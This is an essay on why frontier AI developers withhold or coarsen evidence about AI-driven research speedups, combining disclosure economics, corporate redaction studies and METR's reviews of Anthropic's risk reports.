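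METR had reasons to be cautious in its criticism, so its account is not conclusive. It noted that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier project with several companies, METR also acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

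Anthropic may also have feared regulation. Evidence about bottlenecks and forecasts would help a government judge how soon research might accelerate further, so this fear would lead to many of the same redactions. But the published conclusions count against fear of regulation as the main motive, since a company mainly worried about regulators would have tried harder to keep them private. Anthropic let METR report a doubling of progress, and it told potential investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra points out. It also let METR say in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

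Anthropic's earlier practice provides some further evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. Anthropic was therefore already publishing conclusions without the underlying data months before METR's finding of a doubling attracted attention.

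Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. Proprietary costs do not explain this decision very well. Chan and colleagues consider compute distribution one of the two most sensitive metrics, but Anthropic could have let METR complete the check and then redacted the result, as it did with other evidence. It may have wanted to save staff time, limit what even METR knew, or avoid an embarrassing finding.

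Anthropic might also want to slow other developers because it thinks faster AI research is dangerous. Its stated reason fits both this motive and a commercial one. In September, two months before the assessment appeared, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down.

Anthropic's later behaviour could help distinguish these motives. If it is mainly protecting itself from rivals, it should be willing to show governments the redacted evidence in confidence, and to publish it once competitors have caught up and no longer benefit from the details. If it is mainly worried about regulation, it would resist showing governments the evidence, even in confidence. If it wants to slow the whole field, it might share the evidence with governments but refuse to tell other developers about any method that still worked, even after losing its own lead.

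## Evidence that competition and trade secrecy reduce corporate disclosure

Accounting researchers have used data on thousands of listed American firms to test whether companies withhold information to avoid helping rivals, a question that Anthropic's redactions alone cannot settle. The evidence supports this theory fairly well for details that a competitor could use directly, such as customers' names. For broader figures such as profit forecasts, some studies find that competition and trade secrecy reduce disclosure, and others find that they increase it.

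Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 financial managers, who did not want to give sensitive information to competitors "on a platter". *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) notes that they felt this way even about information that competitors could partly infer from trade journals or conferences. *Disclosure Costs of Relative Performance Evaluation* (Martin and Timmermans, 2025) cites the survey as evidence that the risk of exposing sensitive information is an important barrier to disclosure. But the managers may not have admitted to other reasons, such as hiding poor results, that sound worse than protecting secrets.

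### Redacted contracts

Listed American companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they can redact details that would help competitors. These redactions are useful to researchers because they show that a firm had information and chose to withhold it, which researchers usually cannot tell when a firm discloses nothing.

*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that firms were more likely to redact if they were in a competitive industry or making losses, and less likely if they were issuing long-term debt. When firms redacted, share dealers widened the part of their margin that protects them against better-informed traders, and fewer shares changed hands. Firms therefore seem to accept worse trading conditions for their shares in return for secrecy.

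The main weakness of this evidence is that a redaction doesn't show why the firm made it. A firm that is losing money may be hiding its secrets from rivals or its troubles from shareholders. Bao, Kim and Su tried to separate the two motives by looking at short interest, the amount that investors have bet on a fall in the share price. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms tended to perform worse after asking to redact when short interest was unusually high, and better after asking when it was unusually low. Apparently the first group was concealing bad news and the second was protecting something valuable.

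Oversight affects how much firms redact. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies redacted more often after the SEC reduced its checks on redacted contracts in 2019. Insider trading also became more pronounced, which suggests that at least some of the redacted information mattered to investors.

### Court rulings that made secrets safer

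A better test needs something that changes how much a firm loses by disclosing information without changing the firm's performance. American state courts provided this when they began to adopt the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets an employer stop a worker from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead the worker to use the old employer's trade secrets. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred a former PepsiCo employee from working on drink pricing, marketing and distribution at Quaker.

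States adopted the doctrine at different times, starting in the 1970s, so researchers can compare changes in disclosure at firms in an adopting state with changes elsewhere over the same years. Li and colleagues did this with more than 28,000 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) between 1994 and 2010. They found that firms revealed less about who their customers were after their state adopted the doctrine.

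They chose customer names because a firm certainly knows them and because they matter more to competitors than to investors. Ignorance or a wish to manage the share price is therefore less likely to explain the result. Zhang told Tan, a writer for his university, that if rivals cannot learn a firm's secrets by hiring its staff, they rely more on what it publishes, so publishing does the firm more harm.

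However, Li and Li (2020), in *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information*, used the same rulings and found that firms issued earnings forecasts more often and further ahead. They argue that a competitor can learn from a forecast how much demand to expect, but also needs the firm's formulas, plans or customer lists to exploit that demand, so forecasts do less harm when those are better protected.

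The two results are compatible if rivals use the two items differently. A customer's name can replace what a rival would have learned from a new recruit, so it becomes more valuable to the rival when recruiting is harder. A profit forecast is more useful when combined with the recruit's knowledge, so it becomes less valuable. Whether better protection for secrets increases or reduces disclosure would then depend on the item.

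*The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity* (2020), City University of Hong Kong's summary of a third study of these rulings, reports that they left investors with less information overall. Share prices reflected less information specific to each firm. The firms gained market share and became more valuable, even though investors demanded a higher return for holding their shares.

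All three studies rely on the same legal changes, so any flaw in that design affects all three. The rulings also made it harder for managers to leave, which could affect their reporting for reasons unrelated to rivals. Li and Li tested for this effect by comparing chief executives of different ages and tenures, and found no conclusive evidence of it.

### What firms publish instead

Glaeser (2018), in *The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency*, found that firms that came to rely more on trade secrecy released less proprietary information and more of other kinds. Their overall transparency still fell, so the amount a firm publishes can be a misleading guide to how much outsiders learn. Glaeser used annual reports and later lawsuits to identify firms that relied on trade secrecy. He also used the fact that states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act,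 a model law, at different times.

Heinle, Samuels and Taylor, in the working paper *Proprietary costs and disclosure substitution*, found a similar substitution within company filings. In their model, a required report gives a detailed breakdown, while a voluntary forecast gives only a total. A firm that fears rivals makes the breakdown less informative and offers the total instead. Consistent with this, firms that redacted their required filings tended to make more voluntary disclosures. Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment follow the same pattern, although no rule required that evidence.

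Firms can also disclose less by being vague. *Industry Peer Competition and Management Earnings Forecasts* reports that firms facing more competition from their peers were less likely to forecast earnings as a single number and more likely to give a range. The tendency was stronger among firms that led their industry in sales and firms that did research.

American companies often report no figure for research spending. Some of them do research anyway, although investors might reasonably assume that they do none. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, checked patent records and found that 10.5% of the firms that left the item blank had received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported spending zero. When an outside event forced the firms with patents but no reported figure to change auditors, they became more likely to report research spending, so the omissions were at least partly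 discretionary.

Patents probably miss many firms that do research without reporting it, because a firm that relies on secrecy has less reason to patent. Koh and Reeb's result also doesn't show why a firm left out its research spending. Gefen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) face the same problem with advertising in *The Advertising Disclosure Choice*. Some firms with substantial campaigns don't specify their advertising spending in their accounts, and they might be guarding their strategy or obscuring their performance. Either way, investors notice the gap and ask these firms more questions about advertising on conference calls.

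### Whether rivals use the information

Disclosure creates a proprietary cost only if somebody acts on it. There is less evidence for this link than one might expect from how often managers mention it. *Disclosure Regulation and Competitive Interactions*, which studies the oil and gas reserves that North American companies must report, notes that little was known about whether required disclosures do significant harm through competitors.

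There is some evidence that rivals respond to disclosures. When American carmakers announce higher production, their competitors tend to raise production too. A rule that made firms report their purchase commitments also led dominant firms to change their investment, apparently to influence competitors. Whether they raised or cut it depended on how their strategies interacted with those of their rivals.

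More recent studies look directly at investment. *Do proprietary costs deter insider trading* (2025) finds a link between a firm's investment and share purchases by insiders at rival firms. Such purchases suggest that the insiders expect good news. The link is stronger when the rivals have more to lose from revealing information, as expected if competitors treat the purchases as clues. *Peers' Disclosure of Investment Plans and Market Feedback to Managers* (2024) finds that managers learn more about their own opportunities from stock prices when similar firms publish spending plans. Neither result proves that a rival's response made the disclosing firm worse off.

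Firms sometimes reveal their plans anyway because they want to learn from the response. *Investment Opportunities, Market Feedback, and Voluntary Disclosure* (Fox, Kim and Schonberger, 2026) studies the American shale boom, when new technology unexpectedly created large investment opportunities in oil and gas. Compared with similar firms, oil and gas companies issued more forecasts of their capital spending and fewer forecasts of their earnings. Fox and colleagues think the companies wanted to see how the stock market would react to an uncertain investment. A technological shock can therefore change which figures a firm publishes without making it uniformly more open or more secretive.

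Managers' pay also affects how much they worry about helping rivals. Martin and Timmermans found that executives whose bonuses depend on beating other companies' accounting results issued about 24% fewer earnings forecasts than executives with no such incentive. Executives whose bonuses depend on beating other companies' share returns issued about 41% more forecasts than those judged on relative accounting results, presumably because informing investors can raise the share price. Those judged on accounting results also had about 51% more redaction orders than those judged on share returns. Martin and Timmermans describe these differences as associations, since companies choose how to pay their managers.

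### Why studies of competition disagree

Many earlier studies addressed the simpler question of whether firms in more competitive industries disclose less. *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2014) found that in more concentrated industries, where a few firms dominate, firms issued fewer and shorter-range earnings forecasts and analysts rated their disclosure lower. If higher concentration means less competition, this suggests that firms disclose less when they face less competition. The redactions that Verrecchia and Weber studied seem to suggest the opposite.

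Part of the difficulty is measuring industry concentration. Ali, Klasa and Yeung used census data, which include private companies. Researchers had often used a database of listed companies, and Li and colleagues note that switching to census data overturns many of those earlier results. An industry can look concentrated in the database because most of its firms are private, or because it is in decline and only a few large listed firms remain.

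Even a perfect measure of concentration would not show how much disclosure harms a firm, because five firms may compete fiercely or hardly at all. The number of firms also affects the benefit of disclosure. In a crowded industry, investors can learn about one firm from the others, so each firm gains less by publishing. A researcher who found little disclosure in such an industry could not tell whether firms feared their rivals or saw no benefit in disclosing. Lang and Sul (2014), in *Linking industry concentration to proprietary costs and disclosure*, raised the measurement problem in their critique of the concentration study. They added that theory makes no strong prediction about concentration and that researchers struggle to identify which disclosures really harm a firm. For example, an earnings forecast issued shortly before the results may give a competitor very little useful information.

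Among American firms that analysts follow, those facing more competition from existing rivals tend to issue fewer forecasts, while those facing more from potential entrants tend to issue more. One explanation is that a firm can discourage entry by publishing a modest profit forecast, and competition does seem to make profit forecasts less optimistic. These effects are weaker for industry leaders.

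But Li and colleagues found that the fall in customer disclosure was larger in industries with a greater threat of entry. The difference may again be due to the kind of information disclosed, since a gloomy forecast can deter potential entrants, while a list of customers helps them decide whom to approach.

Disclosure may also rise with investment up to a point and then fall. Larger investments give managers more private information, which should increase disclosure, but they also make that information more useful to competitors. The first effect may be stronger at low levels of investment and the second at high levels.

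A small extension of the fixed-cost model shows how. Let *q* be the probability that a firm has private information and *c* the cost of publishing it, with values and costs measured as fractions of the range from 0 to 100. Outsiders cannot tell a firm that is hiding its value from one that does not know it. The nondisclosure price is therefore an average over both groups, and solving for the threshold gives the share of all firms that publish:

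share publishing = 1 − *cq* − √(1 − *q* + *c*²*q*²)

The table lets the cost rise with the probability, so that *c* is half of *q*.

| Probability of having information | Cost of publishing, out of 100 | Share of firms that publish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 9% |
| 40% | 20 | 14% |
| 60% | 30 | 16% |
| 80% | 40 | 13% |
| 100% | 50 | 0% |

Among listed American firms, across 45,401 firm-years from 2004 to 2016, forecasts became more common as capital spending rose from low levels, then less common at the highest levels. Forecasts of capital spending itself and voluntary announcements about products and markets followed the same pattern. After adjusting for industry and year, the rise from the lowest fifth of firms by capital spending to the next fifth and the fall from the fourth fifth to the highest each exceeded 50%. Disclosure also rises and then falls as firms depend more on a few major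 customers.

A study that fits a straight line to such a curve can find a positive relation, a negative one or no relation, depending on which firms it includes. This would explain many of the conflicting results. The evidence is indirect, because researchers can observe neither the private information nor the cost of revealing it. But any rival explanation would have to account for why the relation changes direction for both investment and customers.

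### How far the findings apply to AI developers

These studies give good reason to expect developers to withhold operational details. A developer's bottlenecks, research workflows and division of compute resemble customer names, because the company knows them and they help competitors more than ordinary investors. The studies are weaker evidence about headline speedup figures, which are closer to profit forecasts. We can't estimate from them how much a developer would withhold, since they describe average differences among thousands of mostly ordinary companies.

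Concentration measures are almost useless here, because a handful of frontier developers would count as a concentrated industry however hard they compete, and before 2026 a database of listed companies would have included Google's parent but missed OpenAI and Anthropic. The curve is a little more helpful. A frontier developer spends heavily and almost certainly has private information about its research, which puts it on the part of the curve where disclosure falls. But few firms in the sample were probably in quite that position.

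The closest parallel to frontier AI developers may be the firms in Martin and Timmermans's study that most often name each other as benchmarks for executive pay. Among firms that judge managers on relative accounting results, those with the most such overlap issued about 35% fewer forecasts and made about 118% more redactions than those with the least. Frontier developers watch each other at least as closely. But a developer whose leaders hold much of their wealth in its shares has incentives more like those of executives judged on share returns, who disclosed more.

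Staff mobility complicates the comparison with the court rulings. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, which rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine, according to Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018). Researchers can move between the two developers more easily than they could under the doctrine, and they can take secrets with them. Li and Li cite a finding that current or former employees were involved in more than 75% of trade-secret cases in state courts.

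If rivals can hire people who know a developer's methods, publishing those methods should harm the developer less, according to the reasoning Li and colleagues applied to customer names. Li and Li's reasoning suggests that publishing a headline figure should then do more harm, because rivals would know enough to act on it. Anthropic did the opposite when it published the headline figure and redacted the details. Perhaps rivals learn only part of what they need from departing staff, who know their own team's work better than the company's forecasts or its overall division of compute. Or the headline figure may have been valuable enough to investors to outweigh the harm.

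Whether a firm is listed or privately owned probably matters more than staff mobility. Nearly all the evidence concerns listed firms, which lose some benefit in the stock market when they stay silent. Until 2026 most frontier developers raised money privately and could show investors their figures in confidence. They lost little by staying silent in public, so even a slight fear of rivals could have been enough to keep them quiet. Ali, Klasa and Yeung found that firms in concentrated industries also preferred to raise money through private placements, which have few disclosure requirements.

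However, firms disclose more when they issue securities, and those that depended heavily on outside finance responded less to the court rulings. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power should therefore publish more than its fear of rivals alone would suggest. Anthropic released much of its speedup data in the same year that it filed to list its shares, which is consistent with this pattern. But its research also seems to have accelerated that year, so it also had more to report.

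Companies that do research value secrecy. In a government survey cited by Shoemaker (2025), 76.2% of them called trade secrets very or somewhat important, a higher share than for any other kind of intellectual property. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu, 2018) notes that industrial managers rank secrecy and lead time (the advantage of being first) far above patents as ways to profit from an innovation.

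If rivals will discover a technique for themselves within months, an AI developer gains little by hiding it for longer, and the harm from disclosing it should fall quickly. Most of the studies record only whether a firm disclosed something in a given year, so they cannot distinguish a firm that never publishes from one that waits six months. That delay could give a developer most of the benefit of secrecy. Developers are therefore likely to keep forecasts and details of current bottlenecks private for the largest share of their useful life, and to release last year's figures much more readily.

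## Silence when outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has measured

Outsiders usually cannot tell a developer that has never measured its speedup from one that has a figure and is hiding it. Economists call this an uncertain information endowment. It lets some developers with bad news stay silent without outsiders assuming the worst, even if publishing costs nothing and the whole audience is sceptical.

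### How innocent silence protects the rest

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye published the standard model in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. To apply it to the earlier example, where a developer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, let *q* be the probability that the developer has a verifiable figure. A developer without a figure cannot prove that it has none. Whether a developer has a figure is unrelated to its speedup, so a developer without one is worth 50 on average.

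Suppose *q* is 50% and every developer starts out silent, so outsiders value each one at 50. Developers that know they are worth more than 50 then publish. The silent group now contains two ignorant developers for every one that is hiding a figure, so its average value falls to about 41.7, rather than to 25 as it would without the ignorant developers. Developers that know they are worth between 41.7 and 50 then publish too, but this lowers the average only to about 41.4, and the process practically stops there.

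In general, the disclosure threshold *T* must equal the average value of everyone who is silent:

*T* = [(1 − *q*) × 50 + *q* × (*T*/100) × (*T*/2)] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × (*T*/100)]

which gives *T* = 100 × √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

| Probability that the developer has a figure (*q*) | Disclosure threshold | Share of silent developers that are hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
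| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

When 90% of developers have measured, about two thirds of the silent ones are withholding a result, and the rest have not measured. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer at 24. That is double the average worth of the developers withholding a result, which is 12, and less than half the average worth of those that have not measured.

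Smith points out that a firm also counts as uninformed in this model if it knows its value but cannot credibly convey it. A developer may therefore count as uninformed if its only evidence is a staff survey that nobody can check.

The threshold for disclosure is always below the average of 50, because the silent group includes developers that have not measured, which are worth 50 on average, and developers that have measured and are worth less. Uncertainty about who has measured therefore cannot explain why a developer would hide a figure it knows is better than average. Smith also mentions a finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no other pattern of disclosure would make outsiders value silence less. Developers that have measured disclose if they are worth more than the silent group's average and stay silent if they are worth less, and both choices lower that average.

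As speedups grow, the share of developers who publish would stay the same under this explanation if *q* did not change, but would rise if silence were due to a fixed cost of informing rivals. If values ran from 0 to 200 and *q* stayed at 50%, the threshold would double to 83 and 29% of developers would still publish. With a fixed cost of 20, the same change in values would raise the share from 60% to 80%.

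Smith thinks the model suits drug companies better than firms forecasting earnings, because outsiders cannot predict when trial results will arrive, while a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. An AI developer falls between the two, since it certainly has the raw data but may never have used it to estimate the speedup.

Publishing once also makes later silence more suspicious. In a 2008 model by Einhorn and Ziv, which Smith summarises, a firm that has information in one period is more likely to have it in the next. If a developer's first survey raised *q* from 50% to 90%, the value of staying silent next time would fall from 41 to 24. A developer that expects worse figures later may therefore hesitate to publish its first survey.

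### Choosing whether to measure

In the model, chance determines whether a developer has a figure, but a real developer can decide whether to measure. If outsiders can see that it has measured, they take silence to mean the worst possible figure, so the developer discloses and receives its true value, which is 50 on average. If they can see that it has not measured, it also receives 50. Any cost of measuring or publishing then makes it better not to measure. Visibly not measuring is one way for a firm to commit itself never to disclose.

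Measuring in secret is more attractive, because the developer can publish a good result and pass off a bad one as ignorance. If *P* is the nondisclosure price, the average gain over staying ignorant is:

(100 − *P*)² / 200

The gain from measuring is 12.5 if outsiders believe that no developers measure, 17 if they think half do, and 29 if they think 90% do. It rises because a developer that hasn't measured loses more by having nothing to show when outsiders think measuring is more common. If measuring costs less than 12.5, every developer does it, outsiders work this out, and silence unravels as before. Developers are then worse off on average, by the cost of measuring, than if none of them could measure. If measuring costs between 12.5 and 50, there are two stable outcomes, one where every developer measures and one where none do.

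If a rule requires developers to publish any figure they have but does not require them to measure, they can no longer gain by hiding a figure. Outsiders then know that a silent developer has not measured, so they value it at 50. Measuring would bring the developer no more than 50 on average, so even a small cost would stop it from measuring.

Staying ignorant can be worth more when the audience makes a yes-or-no decision. Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024) studies a sender and a receiver who start out equally uninformed. The sender can learn as much as it likes in secret and at no cost, but what it learns limits what it can claim. If it can prove news better than what the receiver already believes, the receiver learns everything the sender found out. The sender then gains nothing from deception and influences the decision only by choosing what to learn.

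Suppose a regulator will restrict a developer unless it is at least 70% confident that the developer's research has not dramatically accelerated. If the regulator is already 80% confident, the developer does best not to measure, because it has nothing to gain and a bad result might leak.

If the regulator starts out 50% confident that the developer has not accelerated, it will impose restrictions unless it sees further evidence. A perfect measurement would clear the developer half the time. The developer would do better with a less accurate test that cleared every developer that had not accelerated and 43% of those that had. The developer would then pass 71% of the time, and 70% of the developers that passed would not have accelerated. That is just enough for the regulator to accept the result, even knowing how inaccurate the test is.

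This works only if the developer can prove how strong its evidence is. If it could run several blunt tests and show only the one it passed, the regulator should discount a pass. If the developer cannot prove anything better than what the regulator already believes, Escudé finds that one possible outcome is always that the developer learns nothing and reveals nothing, and that no other outcome is better for the developer.

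A coarse measure helps the developer because the regulator uses a cut-off. Escudé notes that in earlier models, a sender whose payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief does not care how precise its test is. A developer that mainly wants to impress investors therefore has less reason to choose a coarse measure than one that wants to stay below a safety threshold.

Escudé also shows that the receiver should want only conclusive good news to be verifiable, because the sender then has to learn everything. In the example, the developer would have to use the perfect measurement. With research speedups, though, conclusive evidence may not be available to anyone.

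### Why a developer might honestly not know

In 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own mature open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts this as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

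The tools from that trial are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about the speedup today. It is still evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. Anthropic's researchers could also be misestimating their own productivity, though by now they are probably right that AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

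METR considered these figures unreliable, largely because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore tended to miss the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record their time.

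Other methods have different weaknesses. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster with AI in January 2026. The author believed that the staff's true productivity gain was substantially lower, because people use AI most on the tasks where it saves the most time.

In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but the dashboard might not be worth much. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not.

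Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could see the public output of two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

Automatic records avoid faulty impressions but can be hard to combine. *Vibe Coding* describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual output had risen, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. A company would have to decide how to weigh these measures against each other before it could report one figure.

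Better access only partly reduces outsiders' uncertainty. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote after METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He has a reason to play down what Anthropic knows, but METR had seen much of the same data and was also very uncertain. Well-informed outsiders had also misjudged the size of the effect. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

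### The survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a weak measurement to support a reassuring conclusion. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or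 letting staff enter any percentage.

The survey's wording also favoured low answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the high answers can lower the total even without pressure, because any employees who misunderstood the question and answered too low were not asked to clarify.

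One of the five never answered the question directly. The risk report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

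METR also criticised Anthropic's overall argument that ruling out full automation was enough to show that the risk was low. If AI did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people still chose the direction of research, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed, based on its own tests and the model's months of public use, that the risk was very low. The survey resembles the blunt test in the regulator example, since a model could pass it without being clearly safe. But Anthropic gave METR the questions and told it about the missing answer, which is evidence against a deliberate attempt to mislead. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review but did not. Its next published survey, for Mythos Preview, had 130 respondents. The earlier survey seems more likely to have been rushed and badly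 designed, although Anthropic had little incentive to design a tougher one.

### Telling honest difficulty from avoidance

If researchers produce four times as much with AI, taking it away from some of them for a month would lose three quarters of those researchers' output, so a developer could reasonably refuse to run such a trial. Surveys take little effort, and METR has suggested improvements that would add little more, such as defining the question in terms of value and giving priority to managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. A developer that knows about these improvements and keeps using a weaker survey would have difficulty justifying that choice by the effort involved.

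Redwood Research thought Anthropic did not seem very interested in careful surveys, and Redwood would prefer that a third party run them in a standard form across developers. But a reader commenting on Redwood's essay recalled that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called better data on internal acceleration one of his priorities for the year. Anthropic later decided to let METR examine its data, which fits Clark's stated priority better than Redwood's impression.

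Uncertainty alone does not justify complete silence, because a developer can publish a range, as METR did for Anthropic's acceleration. A developer that finds its speedup hard to measure could also publish its survey answers and methods and explain why it doubts them.

Outsiders can also look at where a developer's measurements are missing. If measuring is simply difficult, this should affect favourable and unfavourable results about equally, whereas a developer avoiding bad news will tend to stop measuring, or measure more crudely, where bad news is likely. A single gap is weak evidence of avoidance. For example, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute, but it may only have wanted to save staff time. A missing result would be much harder to explain away if the developer had announced in advance what it would measure and when. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor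 with access to internal data and staff, also makes it harder for a developer to claim it doesn't know.

Sometimes a developer has measured its speedup more precisely than its public statements suggest. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its safety policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic seems to have been genuinely uncertain, but readers of the public version could not tell how close its estimate was to the threshold.

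## Claims that cannot be checked: cheap talk, puffery and outside verification

When Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, the public had no way to check. Most statements about research speedups have this problem, and the unraveling argument fails if developers can say whatever they like. If Grossman's seller could write any number on the box, a seller with three apples would write "100" and buyers would ignore the label. Such unverifiable claims, known as cheap talk, can still inform outsiders, but only if the developer has little incentive to exaggerate.

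### How much cheap talk can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows the truth sends a message, and a receiver decides what to believe. The message itself does not affect either one's payoff. The sender wants the receiver's belief to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias.

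On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, a developer might want outsiders to believe it is worth 10 points more than it is. If it is worth 50, it would like them to think 60. It would dislike being thought worth 90 as much as being thought worth 30, perhaps because investors who believed 90 would later be disappointed.

Exact figures cannot be credible here. If outsiders believed them, a developer whose true figure is 50 would report 60. Outsiders would learn to subtract 10, so the developer would report 70, and outsiders would soon learn nothing from the numbers.

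A rougher claim can be credible. Let the developer say only whether its value is below or above some boundary *T*. Outsiders who hear "below" will guess *T*/2, and those who hear "above" will guess (*T* + 100)/2. A developer exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so the belief it wants has to lie halfway between the two guesses. With *b* for the bias:

*T* + *b* = *T*/2 + 25, which gives *T* = 50 − 2*b*

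With a bias of 10, the boundary is 30. Outsiders guess 15 if a developer says it is below the boundary and 65 if it says it is above. A developer worth 20 wants outsiders to believe it is worth 30. It admits to being below 30 because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

Crawford and Sobel's general result is that *N* different messages can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 100.

| Bias | The most detailed claims that outsiders can believe |
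|---|---|
| 25 or more | None |
| 10 | "Below 30" and "above 30" |
| 5 | "Below 13", "13 to 47" and "above 47" |
| 1 | Seven ranges, from "below 2" to "above 74" |

The ranges get wider towards the top, so the most impressive claims are also the least precise. With a bias of 10, even two messages reduce outsiders' typical error from about 29 points to about 18. But another outcome is always possible, in which outsiders ignore everything the developer says and the developer therefore has no reason to say anything informative.

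The developer also loses from this. Outsiders allow for its bias, so on average it cannot make them overestimate its speedup, and their errors hurt it. If its loss grows with the square of the gap between what outsiders believe and what it wants them to believe, it would do better on average if they could see the truth. It therefore has a reason to arrange verification before it knows its speedup.

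A developer that is about to sell shares probably has a very large bias. If it always prefers a higher valuation, however far above the truth, investors can learn nothing from what it tells only them, unless exaggerating would hurt the developer.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Developers' claims range from remarks that no evidence could contradict to figures that an outsider has examined. The easiest claims to check are not always the most informative about the speedup.

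| Claim | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "meaningfully accelerating" research | Nobody, since no figure would contradict it | How large the effect is |
| Average answer in a staff survey | Someone who can see the questions and answers | Whether staff judge their own productivity correctly |
| Share of code written by AI | Someone with access to the code records | How much time the code saved and whether it was useful |
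| Trend in the capabilities of released models | Anyone who can test the models | How good the unreleased models are, and how much of the trend AI caused |
| Figure confirmed by an outside evaluator | The evaluator, while readers can check only what it publishes | Whether another evaluator would agree |

Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures on code were self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

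It can also be unclear who is making a claim. Anthropic reported its staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift, then said it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with the company's own experience. Redwood Research asked how far Anthropic itself was endorsing the figure. If the estimate turned out to be wrong, Anthropic could say that it had accurately reported what its staff thought.

### How an accurate figure can mislead

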